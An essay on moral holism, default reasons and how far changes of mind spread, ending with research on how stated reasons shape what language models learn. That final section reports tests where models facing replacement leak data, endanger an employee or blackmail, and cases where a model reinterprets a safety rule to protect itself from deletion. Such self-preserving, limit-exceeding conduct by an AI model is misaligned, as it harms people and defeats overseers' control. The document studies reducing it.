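Holism might seem to make every feature equally likely to matter. Little once wrote that any feature can matter morally in the right story, "from shoelace colour to the day of the week". If suffering is no more closely connected to wrongness than shoelace colour is, the man can infer very little about pigs from his discovery about the dog fight.

Particularists answer that some features are default reasons. Dancy says that these "arrive switched on", although circumstances can switch them off, whereas other features need something to switch them on. We need no further explanation when pain counts against an act, but we do need one when it counts in favour, as in the athlete's case.

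McKeever and Ridge argue that this distinction does not mark a deep difference between kinds of feature. Take the view that pleasure counts in favour of an act unless it is sadistic. Pleasure is a default reason if we describe sadism as a disabler that switches the reason off, but not if we describe the absence of sadism as an enabler that switches it on. McKeever and Ridge think the two descriptions differ only in wording. They do accept a more modest version of the distinction, about what needs explaining in a given setting, and think it may be enough for some particularists. That version would still help anyone judging the man. Nobody has to explain why the farmer's shoelaces don't matter, but in a town where suffering usually matters, the man has to explain why it doesn't matter at the farm.

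A default reason need not hold in most cases, as Väyrynen (2004) shows in *Particularism and Default Reasons*. Turtles live to an old age, although most of them die in infancy on their way to the sea. Similarly, promises could by default give reasons to keep them even in what he calls a Nasty World, where people are so deceitful and coercive that most promises result from manipulation. Those promises give no reason to keep them, but an honest one still does. So an agent may have a new value even if it makes no difference in most of the cases the agent meets, as long as a defeater is present in each of those cases.

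### A worked example in default logic

The logician John Horty has turned these ideas into a formal system. He builds on default logic, which the computer scientist Raymond Reiter introduced for reasoning with rules that have exceptions. A default rule $X \rightarrow Y$ allows a reasoner to conclude $Y$ from $X$ unless something interferes. Horty, in *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, uses a variant of the drug example:

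- $\delta_1$: the object looks red → it is red.
- $\delta_2$: a reliable friend says it is not red → it is not red.
- $\delta_3$: you have taken a drug that makes everything look red → $\mathrm{Out}(\delta_1)$.

The friend's word takes priority over appearances, so $\delta_1 < \delta_2$. The expression $\mathrm{Out}(\delta_1)$ means that the reasoner must set $\delta_1$ aside. The task is to find a stable set of rules, one that contains exactly the rules that pass three tests, given the known facts and the set's own conclusions:

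1. The rule's premise holds, and nothing has excluded the rule. Horty then calls the rule "triggered".
2. The facts and the set's conclusions do not contradict the rule's conclusion.
3. No triggered rule with higher priority supports the opposite conclusion.

(Horty adds a further condition to block rules that support only themselves, such as $A \rightarrow A$.)

Suppose the object looks red and your friend says it isn't. The set $\{\delta_1\}$ is not stable, because $\delta_2$ is triggered, has higher priority and supports the opposite conclusion, so $\delta_1$ fails the third test. The set $\{\delta_2\}$ is stable, and you should conclude that the object is not red. If instead your friend is silent and you have taken the drug, $\delta_3$ excludes $\delta_1$, and you have no rule left about the colour. Horty also considers an antidote, which needs a fourth rule: $\delta_4$, you have taken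 the antidote → $\mathrm{Out}(\delta_3)$.

| What you know | Stable set | Surviving conclusion about colour |
|---|---|---|
| It looks red | $\delta_1$ | red |
| It looks red, friend denies it | $\delta_2$ | not red |
| It looks red, drug | $\delta_3$ | none |
| It looks red, friend denies it, drug | $\delta_2,\delta_3$ | not red |
| It looks red, drug, antidote | $\delta_1,\delta_4$ | red |

For Horty, a reason is the premise of a triggered rule. When only the friend disagrees, the red look is still a reason, but it is outweighed. When you have taken the drug and no antidote, it is not a reason. So holism is true in this small system, even though the same general rules apply in every row. This counts against inferring particularism directly from holism, and Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) applies the theory to Dancy's argument for that inference.

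Exclusion works similarly in practical decisions. In an example from Joseph Raz, Colin is deciding whether to send his son to a private school. The school offers a good education, but choosing it would undermine support for public education. Colin has also promised to consider only his son's interests. In Horty's simplified version, the promise excludes the effect on public education from consideration, so Colin should choose the school. He can reach this conclusion while still caring about public education.

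Some sets of rules don't determine a single conclusion. In a standard example that Horty repeats, Quakers are typically pacifists, Republicans typically are not, and Richard Nixon was both. If neither rule has priority, there are two stable sets, one containing each rule. A reasoner may pick one, treat both conclusions as defensible, or accept only what the two sets agree on. In a similar moral case, two people could accept the same reasons and apply them properly, yet reach opposite verdicts.

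The logic also takes its rules as given. Nair and Horty point out that a logic of reasons does not determine which reasons actually hold. If the man proposes the rule "the animal is food → exclude its suffering", we can use default logic to work out what follows from the rule, but not whether the rule is a good one.

### What generalists can concede

Generalists once tended to deny holism. Several now accept much of it and argue that it does less damage than Dancy thinks.

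Schroeder (2008), in *holism, weight, and undercutting*, is willing to grant the particularists' examples. In a familiar case, you see Tom Grabit leave the library, pull a book from under his shirt and run off, which gives you good reason to believe that he stole it. If you then learn that Tom has an identical twin, Tim, many philosophers say that what you saw is no longer any reason to think Tom is the thief. Schroeder adds a third identical sibling, Tam. Concluding that Tom did it would be a worse inference with three siblings than with two, so your evidence must still have had some force in the twin case. Each extra sibling weakens the evidence further, and Schroeder suggests that complete undercutting is the limit of this process. He also suggests that we often say "that's no reason" when we mean that a reason is too weak to be worth mentioning.

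Schroeder concedes that a reason's weight depends on an open-ended range of further facts. Tim's mother may tell you that he is in Thailand, which restores your evidence against Tom, but you may then remember that she is a notorious liar, which weakens it again. To be sure that nothing weakens a reason, you would have to rule out everything that could, just as you would have to check everything to be sure that all swans are white. But Schroeder thinks this shows only that claims about weight are general claims. If he is right about moral reasons too, the man will find it hard to maintain that the pigs' suffering counts for nothing, and will more likely end up arguing about how much it counts.

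I would not expect weakening to explain every exception, however.

A reason that loses all its weight still doesn't become a reason for the opposite conclusion, so if the crowd's pleasure makes the dog fight worse, there must be a second reason, perhaps that it is bad to delight in cruelty. In another counterexample, from Horty, a captain orders a soldier to do something, a major orders him not to, and a colonel tells him to ignore the major. If the colonel had merely lowered the weight of the major's order below some threshold, the captain's order, which is weaker still, would fall below it too. But the soldier should now obey the captain.

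Väyrynen accepts that reasons can vary with context, and allows for this by giving principles three parts. A principle identifies a feature that favours some response, it has hedges that limit where the feature does so, and it has a normative basis, the value that explains both. Many egalitarians, for example, think we have a reason to remove an inequality, but not if the worse-off people are worse off through their own choice. If their principle is based on fairness between people, this exception makes sense, because a disadvantage that someone chose is not unfair. The hedges need not form a finite list, but the basis gives us a way to recognise new exceptions.

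If the man objected to the dog fight because suffering is bad for the creature that suffers, then a fact about the farm can undercut his reason only if it bears on whether the pigs' suffering is bad for them. The price of bacon doesn't. It might help to outweigh the suffering, but then the suffering still counts, and he should object more readily when the price falls. Much of this depends on whether he has correctly identified the basis of his objection, since a different basis would allow different exceptions.

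Other generalists write the exceptions into the principle. "Keep your promises" becomes "keep your promises unless the act is immoral", then "unless the act is immoral or someone forced you to promise", and so on. They concede that the simple principle was false. Dancy objects that this process has no obvious stopping point, and that the long version no longer states a reason, but only guarantees that it contains one. If you promised to help a friend move, your reason for helping is just the promise. The philosopher Richard Holton avoids the growing list by adding the clause "and that's it" to each principle, as in "if an act is a lie, and that's it, then it is wrong". The clause means that no other principle overrides this one, given the facts. In exchange, he concedes that no finite set of principles covers all of morality.

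Holism does not even rule out principles without exceptions. Schroeder (2007), in *A Matter of Principle*, points out that a generalization could divide the possible cases into those where a feature counts in favour, those where it counts against, and those where it does neither. Kant arguably held a principle like this, on which someone's happiness counts in favour of an act only when it is consistent with the moral law. Dancy replies that if holism is true, such divisions would be "cosmic accidents". McKeever and Ridge disagree. They argue that a wise person can reliably judge a wide range of unfamiliar cases, and that this would be impossible unless a finite number of features, enablers and defeaters worked in regular ways. Their critics answer that they overestimate how far practical wisdom extends, and that even a wise person may fail in completely new circumstances.

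### What remains of the demand for spread

Dancy denies that the man may argue "it mattered there and so it must matter here", but he recommends a weaker thought: "this feature mattered there, and so it might well matter here". The man should therefore go and look at the farm. Dancy also accepts that when a feature counts in one case but not in a similar one, something must explain why, presumably another difference between the two cases. Dancy's requirement is close to what universalizability and supervenience already required, but it adds that the difference must explain why the reason fails.

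With $R$ for reach and $S$ for spread as before, and leaving aside the cases that the man already judged correctly, the demand that survives holism is

$$\forall x\in R\setminus S\;\;\exists d:\; d \text{ defeats the reason in } x.$$

Every case that stays the same needs a defeater. A stronger demand would be that there is a finite list $L$, available beforehand, which contains them all:

$$\exists L\;\;\forall x\in R\setminus S\;\;\exists d\in L:\; d \text{ defeats the reason in } x.$$

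The weaker demand does not imply the stronger one, and holism is a problem only for the stronger one. A list of exceptions written before a test may therefore be incomplete, and an exception that nobody foresaw may be genuine.

Dancy's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several views on whether the man must be able to say what the defeater is. A generalist might require a principle that separates the farm from the dog fight, while a particularist might require only some reason to judge them differently. On a still more lenient view, he could say that there is a difference without knowing what it is. That seems reasonable for a while, since people often sense a difference before they can describe it. But a man who likes bacon has a motive to sense one, and Dancy acknowledges the worry that people can always find some difference when they want to make an exception for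 themselves.

The man can test a proposed defeater in the same way as the earlier excuse about companionship. If he says that the pigs' suffering does not count because they are food, he can consider a farm that keeps dogs in the same cages for their meat. If he condemns that farm, being food is not enough to defeat his reason. Under holism, he can answer that being food defeats the reason for pigs and not for dogs, but then he has to explain that difference. If he keeps looking and never finds a fact about pigs that bears on how much their suffering matters, the most likely explanation is that nothing defeats his reason and that his view of the pig farm falls short even by Dancy's standards.

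## How far changes of mind spread in people

If the man never connects the dog fight with the pig farm, he is like many other people. Psychologists and political scientists have measured how far changes of mind spread, usually by persuading people about one issue and then asking them about others. Most of these experiments concern political opinions rather than moral values, and in many of them the change hardly spread.

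### Opinions that go together and opinions that move together

In 1964 the American political scientist Philip Converse distinguished two ways a person's opinions can be connected. Static constraint is how well we can predict a person's other opinions from one of them. Dynamic constraint is how strongly a change in one opinion tends to cause matching changes in related ones. He thought both were weak among ordinary voters, who in his view mostly pick up new opinions from other people without working out how these fit with their old ones.

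Static constraint is the easier of the two to measure because it takes only one survey. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) tested for a correlation between social and economic views in 83 countries and found it in only 19, nearly all of them wealthy. In those countries, the correlation was strongest among people interested in politics.

Neither kind of constraint implies the other. Suppose people's views on dog fighting and pig farming are uncorrelated in the man's town. Then everyone watches a documentary, and their disapproval of both rises by one point on a ten-point scale. The two opinions have moved together perfectly, but their correlation is still zero. Opinions can also correlate without moving together, for instance because people copy a whole set of them from their party. The psychologist Mark Brandt made a similar point in the podcast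 *How we connect our political beliefs* (Grossmann, 2022). He said that correlations from a single survey mainly show where a society divides, and are a poor guide to what one person would do after changing one opinion.

### Persuading people about one issue

To test for dynamic constraint, a researcher has to change one opinion and see whether others change. In *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, Coppock and Green (2022) let $Z_A$ be information that bears directly on issue A but not on issue B, $Y_A$ and $Y_B$ be a person's opinions on the two issues, and $I$ be whatever belief system links them. Opinions are dynamically constrained if some of the effect of $Z_A$ runs through $I$. A change in both opinions doesn't prove this, because the information may have affected each one separately. If only $Y_A$ changes, the effect did not run through $I$, since Coppock and Green assume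 that a belief system that influences one of the opinions influences both.

In Coppock and Green's first study, people read one of four real newspaper opinion pieces or none. The pieces argued for libertarian positions on Amtrak and transport funding, a flat tax, veterans' health care and the regulation of Wall Street. Everyone then answered four questions on each issue. Coppock and Green ran the study on two online samples, from MTurk and Lucid, and an "elite" sample of congressional staffers, journalists, political professionals and people in finance. The effects below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers normally vary.

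| Sample | People | Correlation between answers on different issues | Average effect on the target issue | Average effect on the other issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTurk | 3,001 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.004 |
| Elite | 2,181 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Lucid | 2,524 | 0.00 | 0.245 | −0.02 |

Of 48 effects on target issues, 39 were statistically significant, and 35 remained so after a correction for testing many effects at once. Of 144 effects on other issues, only nine were significant, when chance alone should produce about seven, and none remained significant after the correction. *Errata On Coppock and Green (2022)* corrects the article's pooled effect on other issues from 1.4% of the effect on the target issue to −1.7%. The 95% interval runs from −8% to 6%, so the change of sign makes no practical difference. A month later, the persuasion had faded somewhat but was still significant, and it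 still had not spread to other issues.

The elites are the most interesting group because their opinions on different issues were somewhat correlated, yet persuading them on one issue did not detectably change their opinions on others. But the evidence about them is less precise. Their interval reaches 26%, so elites who read the op-ed on Amtrak might have shifted on the flat tax by about a quarter as much as on Amtrak without the study detecting it.

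All four op-eds complain about government waste or interference in markets, and Coppock and Green treat this shared complaint as what should have carried over to other issues. But people who read an op-ed may not have drawn a general conclusion about government from it. Someone can learn that veterans wait months for a doctor, conclude that this one service is badly run, and have no reason to think differently about bank regulation.

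### The same consideration in a new case

Coppock and Green's second study comes closer to testing a general reason, because the same consideration bears on several questions. They asked 1,087 people whether employers should have the right to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians. For a random part of the sample, the question specified employers "who have deeply held religious convictions". Everyone then answered four more questions in which traditional religious values also conflict with something else. The researchers later repeated the study with 2,954 people.

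| Question | Effect of mentioning religious conviction | Effect in the replication |
|---|---|---|
| Employers may refuse to hire gay men and lesbians (1–7) | +0.44 | +0.41 |
| Excuse officials with religious objections from issuing same-sex marriage licences (share agreeing) | −0.003 | −0.038 |
| Amend the constitution to outlaw same-sex marriage (1–7) | +0.217 | +0.049 |
| Let school football coaches lead Christian prayer (1–7) | −0.075 | −0.014 |
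| Amend the constitution to require daily school prayer (1–7) | +0.087 | +0.019 |

Mentioning religious conviction clearly changed people's answers about hiring, but the change did not spread to the other questions. The published table marks only one other effect as significant, and it is in the opposite direction. In the replication, people who had just read about religious employers were about four percentage points less willing to excuse the officials in the marriage licence question. Yet these opinions normally go together, as answers to the five questions correlated at between 0.3 and 0.7.

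The answers may not show a change of mind that failed to spread. People seemed to accept religious conviction as a reason in the question about hiring and ignore it in the next one, about marriage licences, but the added words also changed which employers the hiring question was about. Someone who had always thought that only devout employers deserve an exemption would answer the two versions differently without changing their mind, so there would be no revision to spread. The question about marriage licences also mentioned the officials' religious objections to everybody, so people who had read the plain version about hiring now had the same consideration in front of them.

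The reason also probably doesn't apply to all four questions. If the reason is that nobody should have to act against their conscience, it applies to the officials unless their public office overrides it. But it hardly supports requiring every school to recite a daily prayer, and may well count against such a requirement.

For their third study, Coppock and Green looked for a case where a change of mind seemed especially likely to spread. They reanalysed and repeated an experiment by Kris-Stella Trump and Ariel White, who showed people the same data on American income inequality in one of two graphs. The vertical axis of the first ran from 0 to 100, which made the rise look small, while the second zoomed in, which made it look dramatic. The share of people who believed that inequality had increased was higher among those who saw the second graph, by 26 percentage points in the original experiment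 and 23 in the replication. But the second graph reduced support for the fairness of the economic system by only 0.18 standard units in the original and 0.07 in the replication, and neither effect was statistically significant.

These averages include everyone whose belief about inequality did not change. If the graph affected views of fairness only through that belief, we can roughly estimate the effect on those who did change by dividing one number by the other. In the replication this gives

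$$\frac{-0.07}{0.23}\approx -0.3$$

standard units, with a margin of error of nearly 0.6 either way. That is compatible with no effect at all and with quite a large one. The study therefore rules out much less than the first one does. Nor is there any inconsistency in thinking that inequality has grown and that the system is fair, if you believe the rich have earned their money.

### Where changes of mind do spread

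Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt (2022) got a more positive result in *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*. They surveyed Americans on many political attitudes and used the answers to estimate a network in which some attitudes lie closer together than others. Before the second round, they registered predictions of which attitudes would change and by how much. Then they gave randomly chosen participants a message designed to change one attitude, on terrorism or banking in the first experiment (3,004 people) and on crime or banking in the second (2,999). The targeted attitudes changed, and so did others, with those closer to the target typically changing more. Brandt told Grossmann that these secondary changes were "not big", since they follow from persuasive effects that are usually small.

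Other researchers have found that the spread of a change depends on how closely related the issues are. *Lateral Attitude Change* (Bohner, Linne and colleagues, 2020) reviews experiments in which changes spread between recycling and climate change, or between antibiotics and growth hormones in farming, but not between gun control and climate change. This dependence may explain part of the disagreement with Coppock and Green, whose op-eds dealt with issues as unrelated as trains and veterans' hospitals.

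But being close in a person's mind is different from being covered by the same reason. The man probably classes dog fighting as a blood sport and pig farming as food production, so the two may be far apart in his network even though his reason covers both. The unlicensed dog may be closer to dog fighting. If his opinions changed in order of closeness, Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt's method could predict the changes very well, but he would still be misjudging his neighbour.

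*Extended Persuasion* (Bustos, Paredes and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Wolstenholme and colleagues that is closer to the man's case. People read about the effects of red and processed meat on health, the environment or both. They ate less of it, and those reductions predicted less willingness to eat other meat and dairy. The environmental reason plausibly applies to dairy too, since cows produce both red meat and milk, but a health warning about processed meat less obviously applies to milk.

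*Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) reports the best-known exception to narrow change, a door-to-door experiment in South Florida. In a trial involving 501 voters, 56 canvassers held conversations of about ten minutes that encouraged voters to take the perspective of transgender people. The conversations reduced prejudice for at least three months. PBS's *Face to face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice, study says* puts the effect at about 10 points on a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate how warmly they feel towards a group. By comparison, Americans' ratings of gay men and lesbians rose by only 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. According to Coppock and Green, the conversations also changed opinions on gay rights.

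That is roughly what we would expect if the voters had accepted a reason, since anyone who has thought about what it is like to face prejudice has thought about something gay people face too. But by Coppock and Green's logic, we can't be sure, because a conversation about prejudice might affect opinions about both groups directly.

### Generalization and displacement

Psychologists use the term "lateral attitude change" for cases where an attempt to change someone's attitude to one topic affects their attitudes to related topics. The theory distinguishes two patterns. In generalization, the attitude to the original topic changes and the change extends to related topics. In displacement, people's stated attitude to the original topic doesn't change, but their attitudes to related topics do.

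The theory explains both patterns by a quick, automatic response followed by a more deliberate one. A message against a policy creates a negative association, which spreads to whatever else the person links with the policy. The person then considers whether to endorse the negative reaction. By default they do, and the change in attitude generalizes to the related topics. If they reject the reaction, perhaps because they distrust the source, they keep their stated view of the policy but may not think to correct their attitudes to the related topics.

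Displacement would be a strange way to revise one's values. The man would reject an argument against dog fighting and go on tolerating dog fights, yet come to dislike greyhound racing. He would have accepted no reason for the change, so it would be value drift.

The idea comes partly from a 1997 experiment by Alvaro and Crano on attitudes to gun control and gay men in the US military. Students resisted a message on one of these issues when it came from a minority of their fellow students, but changed their views on the other issue. Bohner and colleagues tried to produce a similar effect with 180 students in Bielefeld. Some read five arguments against an unconditional basic income that supposedly came from 20% of students at their university, others read the same arguments attributed to 80%, and a control group read none.

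The minority's arguments were as persuasive as the majority's. On a scale from −100 to 100, support for a basic income averaged about −6 and −9 in these two groups, compared with +25 in the control group. Since nobody had rejected the message, the researchers could not test for displacement. They found no generalization to any of the four related topics: longer primary schooling, inclusive schools, online supermarkets and quotas for women in senior management.

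In earlier attempts, the same laboratory had told people to ignore the information or warned them that it was made up, but it still influenced them. Displacement remains largely untested because researchers have struggled to get people to reject a message. The lack of generalization is less surprising, since one of the five arguments, that a basic income would weaken children's motivation to get a good education, has no bearing on online supermarkets.

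### Pointing out the connection

People might extend their changes of mind further if someone pointed out where their views conflict. Coppock and Green tested this in the surveys for their second study. They asked whether people preferred a smaller government with fewer services or a larger one with more, and then whether they wanted more or less federal spending on education. According to the errata, 30% of the original sample and 24% of the replication sample contradicted themselves. The researchers pointed out the contradiction to a random half of this group, let them answer the education question again, and then asked about spending on Social Security, Medicare, health care for low-income families, defence and foreign aid.

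Supporters of small government who received no correction averaged +0.32 in the original sample and +0.23 in the replication, on a scale from −1 (cut all five) to +1 (increase all five). The correction lowered these averages by 0.17 and 0.15, respectively. People who preferred a larger government seemed to move in the opposite direction, as they should have, but there were too few of them to be sure.

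People can apply a general view to new cases when someone points out an inconsistency. But the correction closed only part of the gap. On average, the supporters of small government still wanted to spend more, and some of them may have changed their answers only to avoid being criticised again. Coppock and Green suspect that political elites come to hold such consistent opinions because party leaders, interest groups and commentators criticise them whenever they depart from the expected position.

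A gentler hint seems to do much less. In *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies*, the researcher Turgut Keskintürk (2025) suggests that people seldom look for inconsistencies because looking takes effort. Let $\rho_i$ be the belief that has just changed and $\rho_j$ a related belief, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The discomfort of inconsistency is $\lambda(\rho_i-\rho_j)^2$, where $\lambda$ measures how much the person minds. Searching one's beliefs costs $k$, and a cue that points out the connection multiplies this cost by some $c$ below 1. The person searches only if

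$$\lambda(\rho_i-\rho_j)^2 > ck.$$

Because the gap is squared, a small change of mind produces very little discomfort. A gap of 0.1 is only a ninth as uncomfortable as a gap of 0.3. If the model is right, experiments that shift opinions slightly should rarely find any spread, even in people who would adjust after a major change of mind.

To test the effect of cues, Keskintürk gave 2,414 Americans information about either income inequality or social mobility, and told some of them that, according to some experts, the two may be linked. The information had large effects on beliefs about its own topic but did not significantly change beliefs about the other, with or without the cue. *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies* describes the effects with the cue as in the expected direction but highly imprecise, so the cue may have helped a little. The cue was also rather vague, and didn't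 explain what someone who had revised one belief should now think about the other.

Thinking harder about the original topic might also help a change of mind spread. Bustos and colleagues asked 157 people to read a message for or against coffee while remembering either a three-digit number, which left them free to think, or an eleven-digit one, and then asked about chocolate. Each additional point of liking for coffee went with 0.68 points more liking for chocolate among people with the short number, and 0.33 among those with the long one. The researchers interpret this to mean that careful thought causes more change in attitudes the message didn't address, though the effect is small by their measure ($f^2=0.043$).

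That interpretation goes further than the data. The message affected attitudes to chocolate, but not significantly more among the people who were free to think. The groups differed in how closely the two attitudes matched, but that may just be because people holding an eleven-digit number in their heads answer less carefully.

The other experiment in the same paper shows why more spread isn't always better. In it, 213 students listed good or bad points of the Mediterranean diet, then rated overweight people in what they thought was a separate study. Among students who listed many thoughts, those who liked the diet more had a lower opinion of overweight people, but there was no significant link among those who listed few. The difference is again small ($f^2=0.026$), and whether students listed good or bad points made no significant difference to their ratings of overweight people. But if the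 researchers are right that thinking helped the attitude spread, it spread further than it should have, because a diet being healthy is no reason to think less of anyone.

### Why so little spread?

Suppose the man's whole town turned against dog fighting, and a survey found that nobody had changed their mind about pig farms. People could give identical survey answers for different reasons. Some may have concluded only that this particular fight was cruel, without accepting any general reason. Others may have accepted that animal suffering matters but never thought about the farms. Others may have thought about the farms and decided that producing food makes a relevant difference.

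A simple model helps to show what the numbers can tell us. Among the people who change their mind on the target issue, let $g$ be the share who accept a general reason that covers the other issue. Let $a$ be the share of those who apply it there, and $n$ the share of those who find no relevant difference. If they shift as much on the other issue as on the first, and nobody else shifts, then

$$\text{spread ratio}=g\times a\times n.$$

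In Coppock and Green's first study, the upper end of the pooled interval was 6%. At least one of the three shares must then be below 40%, since $0.4^3$ is 0.064. But we can't tell from the ratio which share is low, and only a low $a$ would mean that people failed to apply a reason they had accepted. A low $n$ might reflect good judgement or a convenient excuse.

Some people surely see relevant differences between cases. An official who issues marriage licences acts for the state, while a private employer does not, and that difference alone could explain the result on licences. In Keskintürk's experiment, most people who saw their answers on inequality and mobility side by side called them consistent, and many of the others said the issues were complicated. They may have been right, though people are worse at noticing inconsistency in themselves than in others.

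The experiment on government spending is the most plausible case of people failing to apply a reason they accept. Participants had stated a general view before answering, and they moved towards it once someone pointed out that their answers conflicted with it. This fits a theory described by the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute, in which people's discomfort depends on how much attention they pay to their inconsistencies. It also fits moral consistency reasoning, which starts only when someone compares two cases.

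Attention may not be enough, however. The psychologists Keith Holyoak and Derek Powell argue that people reach moral judgements by seeking coherence among many beliefs at once. *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (2025) calls coherence perhaps the most fundamental constraint on attitudes, which are connected by meaning, logic and people's understanding of causes. On this view, the man's new judgement gives him reason to change his opinion of the farm, but he also believes that the farmer is a decent person, that people have to eat and that nobody else objects, and these beliefs make him less likely to change it. Brandt told Grossmann about simulations in which changing one attitude left others unchanged because connected attitudes hold each other in place. The man could then accept his reason, think about the farm and barely change his opinion of it.

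For the op-eds and the arguments about basic income, the most likely explanation is that most people never accepted a general reason. Each message argued about a single policy, and the researchers did not ask readers what had persuaded them. If a reader concluded only that Amtrak wastes money, she was right not to change her opinion of the flat tax.

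## How stated reasons shape what a language model learns

The researchers who handed out op-eds could not tell which reasons, if any, their readers had accepted. Developers training a language model can add a reason to the training material, keep everything else the same, and see whether the reason affects where the model's behaviour changes.

### The same cheeses, two explanations

Li and colleagues tested this with preferences about cheese. They took two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta that had not yet been trained to hold conversations, and midtrained each on a different set of documents about the assistant it would become. In one set, the assistant prefers certain cheeses because they are affordable and easy to find, and in the other, it prefers the same cheeses because they are American. The pro-America set they published contains 6,400 documents in formats such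 as surveys, product reviews, podcast transcripts and forum threads. A quarter of them cover what makes a cheese count as American, and 800 cover the foreign cheeses the assistant dislikes.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats, in which the assistant states cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, and tested them on other subjects. The affordability copy consistently preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the pro-America copy took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese chats generalized less well.

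The chats cannot explain why the two copies differ, since both copies had the same ones. Nor could they have settled which value to learn. Suppose that in every pair of cheeses the preferred one is both cheaper and more American. Let $E$ be the chats, $r_1$ the reason "it is affordable" and $r_2$ the reason "it is American". An ideal learner would compare the two reasons like this:

$$\frac{P(r_1\mid E)}{P(r_2\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid r_1)}{P(E\mid r_2)}\times\frac{P(r_1)}{P(r_2)}.$$

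Both reasons predict the chats equally well, so the first factor on the right is 1, and a million more chats of the same kind would leave it at 1. The documents change the last factor, which is how plausible each reason was beforehand. The two reasons overlap on every chat and differ only on other cases, such as an expensive American guitar. The equation shows what the documents can add that the chats can't, though a language model doesn't calculate these odds.

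The effect is less reliable than the original result suggests. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment on six models. They point out that the documents could make a model more pro-American directly, whatever it later learns about cheese, or could change what it learns from the cheese chats. Only the second would be a case of a stated reason guiding how a preference spreads. To isolate it, they took a score $T$ for the value in question and calculated

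$$\bigl[T(\text{documents and chats})-T(\text{chats})\bigr]-\bigl[T(\text{documents})-T(\text{neither})\bigr],$$

which is positive if the documents do more when the chats follow them. With six models and two values they had twelve results. Six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. For Llama, the figure was +0.16 for America and −0.04 for affordability, while for a model called Mistral Nemo it was +0.01 and +0.20. Baines and colleagues trained each version only once, so any single failure could be bad luck. Still, the documents seem to have worked partly by direct influence, which they saw strong evidence of, and only sometimes by explaining the chats.

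### When examples contradict the reason

Baines and colleagues also built a cleaner version of the experiment, in which a model assigns trading runs to ships' crews in an invented world. They trained some models on documents about clerks who follow a Charter, a set of rules based loosely on egalitarian principles, and others on documents about clerks who maximize profit. They then fine-tuned all the models on 8,192 examples in which the Charter and profit favoured the same crew. In test cases where the two conflicted, the Charter models followed the Charter 90% of the time and the profit models chose profit 92% of the time.

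The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that went against the documents. The Charter models now followed the Charter only 13% of the time, and the profit models chose profit 46% of the time. This is less surprising given the equation. If each contrary example is even twice as likely under one reason as under the other, 164 of them multiply the odds by $2^{164}$, which should outweigh any number of documents if the learner trusts its examples. But real training data contain mistakes, and a developer who relies on documents to convey a reason would not want a few bad examples to replace it.

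When asked about the Charter in conversation, the models that had mostly stopped following it discussed and endorsed it about as often as the models that still followed it. A model's stated reasons are therefore poor evidence of how it will act.

Another of these experiments tests more directly how far a change spreads. The Charter has seven clauses, but the fine-tuning examples illustrated only five. If the model had accepted that it should follow the Charter, its behaviour should have changed for the other two as well. Midtraining raised compliance with those two clauses from 19% to 53% in the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced worked examples of the two clauses in the documents with general descriptions. So part of the apparent spread from reasons to new cases came from those examples.

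### Accepting replacement

Li and colleagues also tried midtraining on a more serious problem. In their tests, the model handles a company's email, discovers that the company may be about to replace it, and has a chance to prevent this, for instance by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The Model Spec behind the midtraining documents explains why fear of termination can distort judgement, and why an agent with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the ends justify the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning chats were short single exchanges, quite unlike the tests.

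The table shows how often two versions of Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, misbehaved.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor chats | 68% | 54% |
| Chats with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then the same kind of chats | 5% | 7% |

The middle row is a strong baseline based on deliberative alignment, in which the model learns from replies that reason about the spec before answering. Neither the documents alone nor the chats alone worked nearly as well as the two combined. Baines and colleagues retested the published models and measured 3% and 11% for the bottom row, so the result holds up well.

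The advantage depends on how many chats the developers use. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and varied the chats from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, they needed 10 to 60 times fewer chats for similar performance. But on Qwen3, with the most chats, the baseline also reached nearly zero. The documents may mainly have reduced the number of chats needed there, or the test may have become too easy to reveal any further benefit.

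The documents also gave some protection against contrary examples. Baines and colleagues found that when 2% of the chats taught the opposite lesson, misbehaviour in Qwen2.5 rose from 6% to 31%, while the version without midtraining reached 65%. When 20% of the chats did, the midtrained model's misbehaviour rose to 67%, about the same as before any of this training.

### Bare rules, explained rules and more rules

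The blackmail results do not show that the explanations in the documents mattered, because the documents also said what the model should do. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues wrote three specs around the same five rules. The first gave only the rules and what they prescribe. The second added the values and motivations behind each rule, and the third split each rule into more detailed subrules until it was as long as the second. The amount of training text was the same for all three.

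Explanations and subrules both reduced misbehaviour, which suggests that reasons are not the only thing that helps in new situations. A long enough list of rules can also cover situations that a short one misses. Explanations had a clearer advantage against what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify something harmful. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* gives an example in which a model treats its own deletion as the kind of irreversible action that a rule exists to prevent. In Qwen2.5, the rate of policy misuse was 20% with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

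In this kind of misuse, the model applies a rule too broadly. A rule against irreversible actions exists to protect people from damage they cannot undo, and someone who understands that will find it harder to use the rule to justify blackmail. The man who says that pigs do not count because they are food makes the opposite mistake of applying a reason too narrowly.

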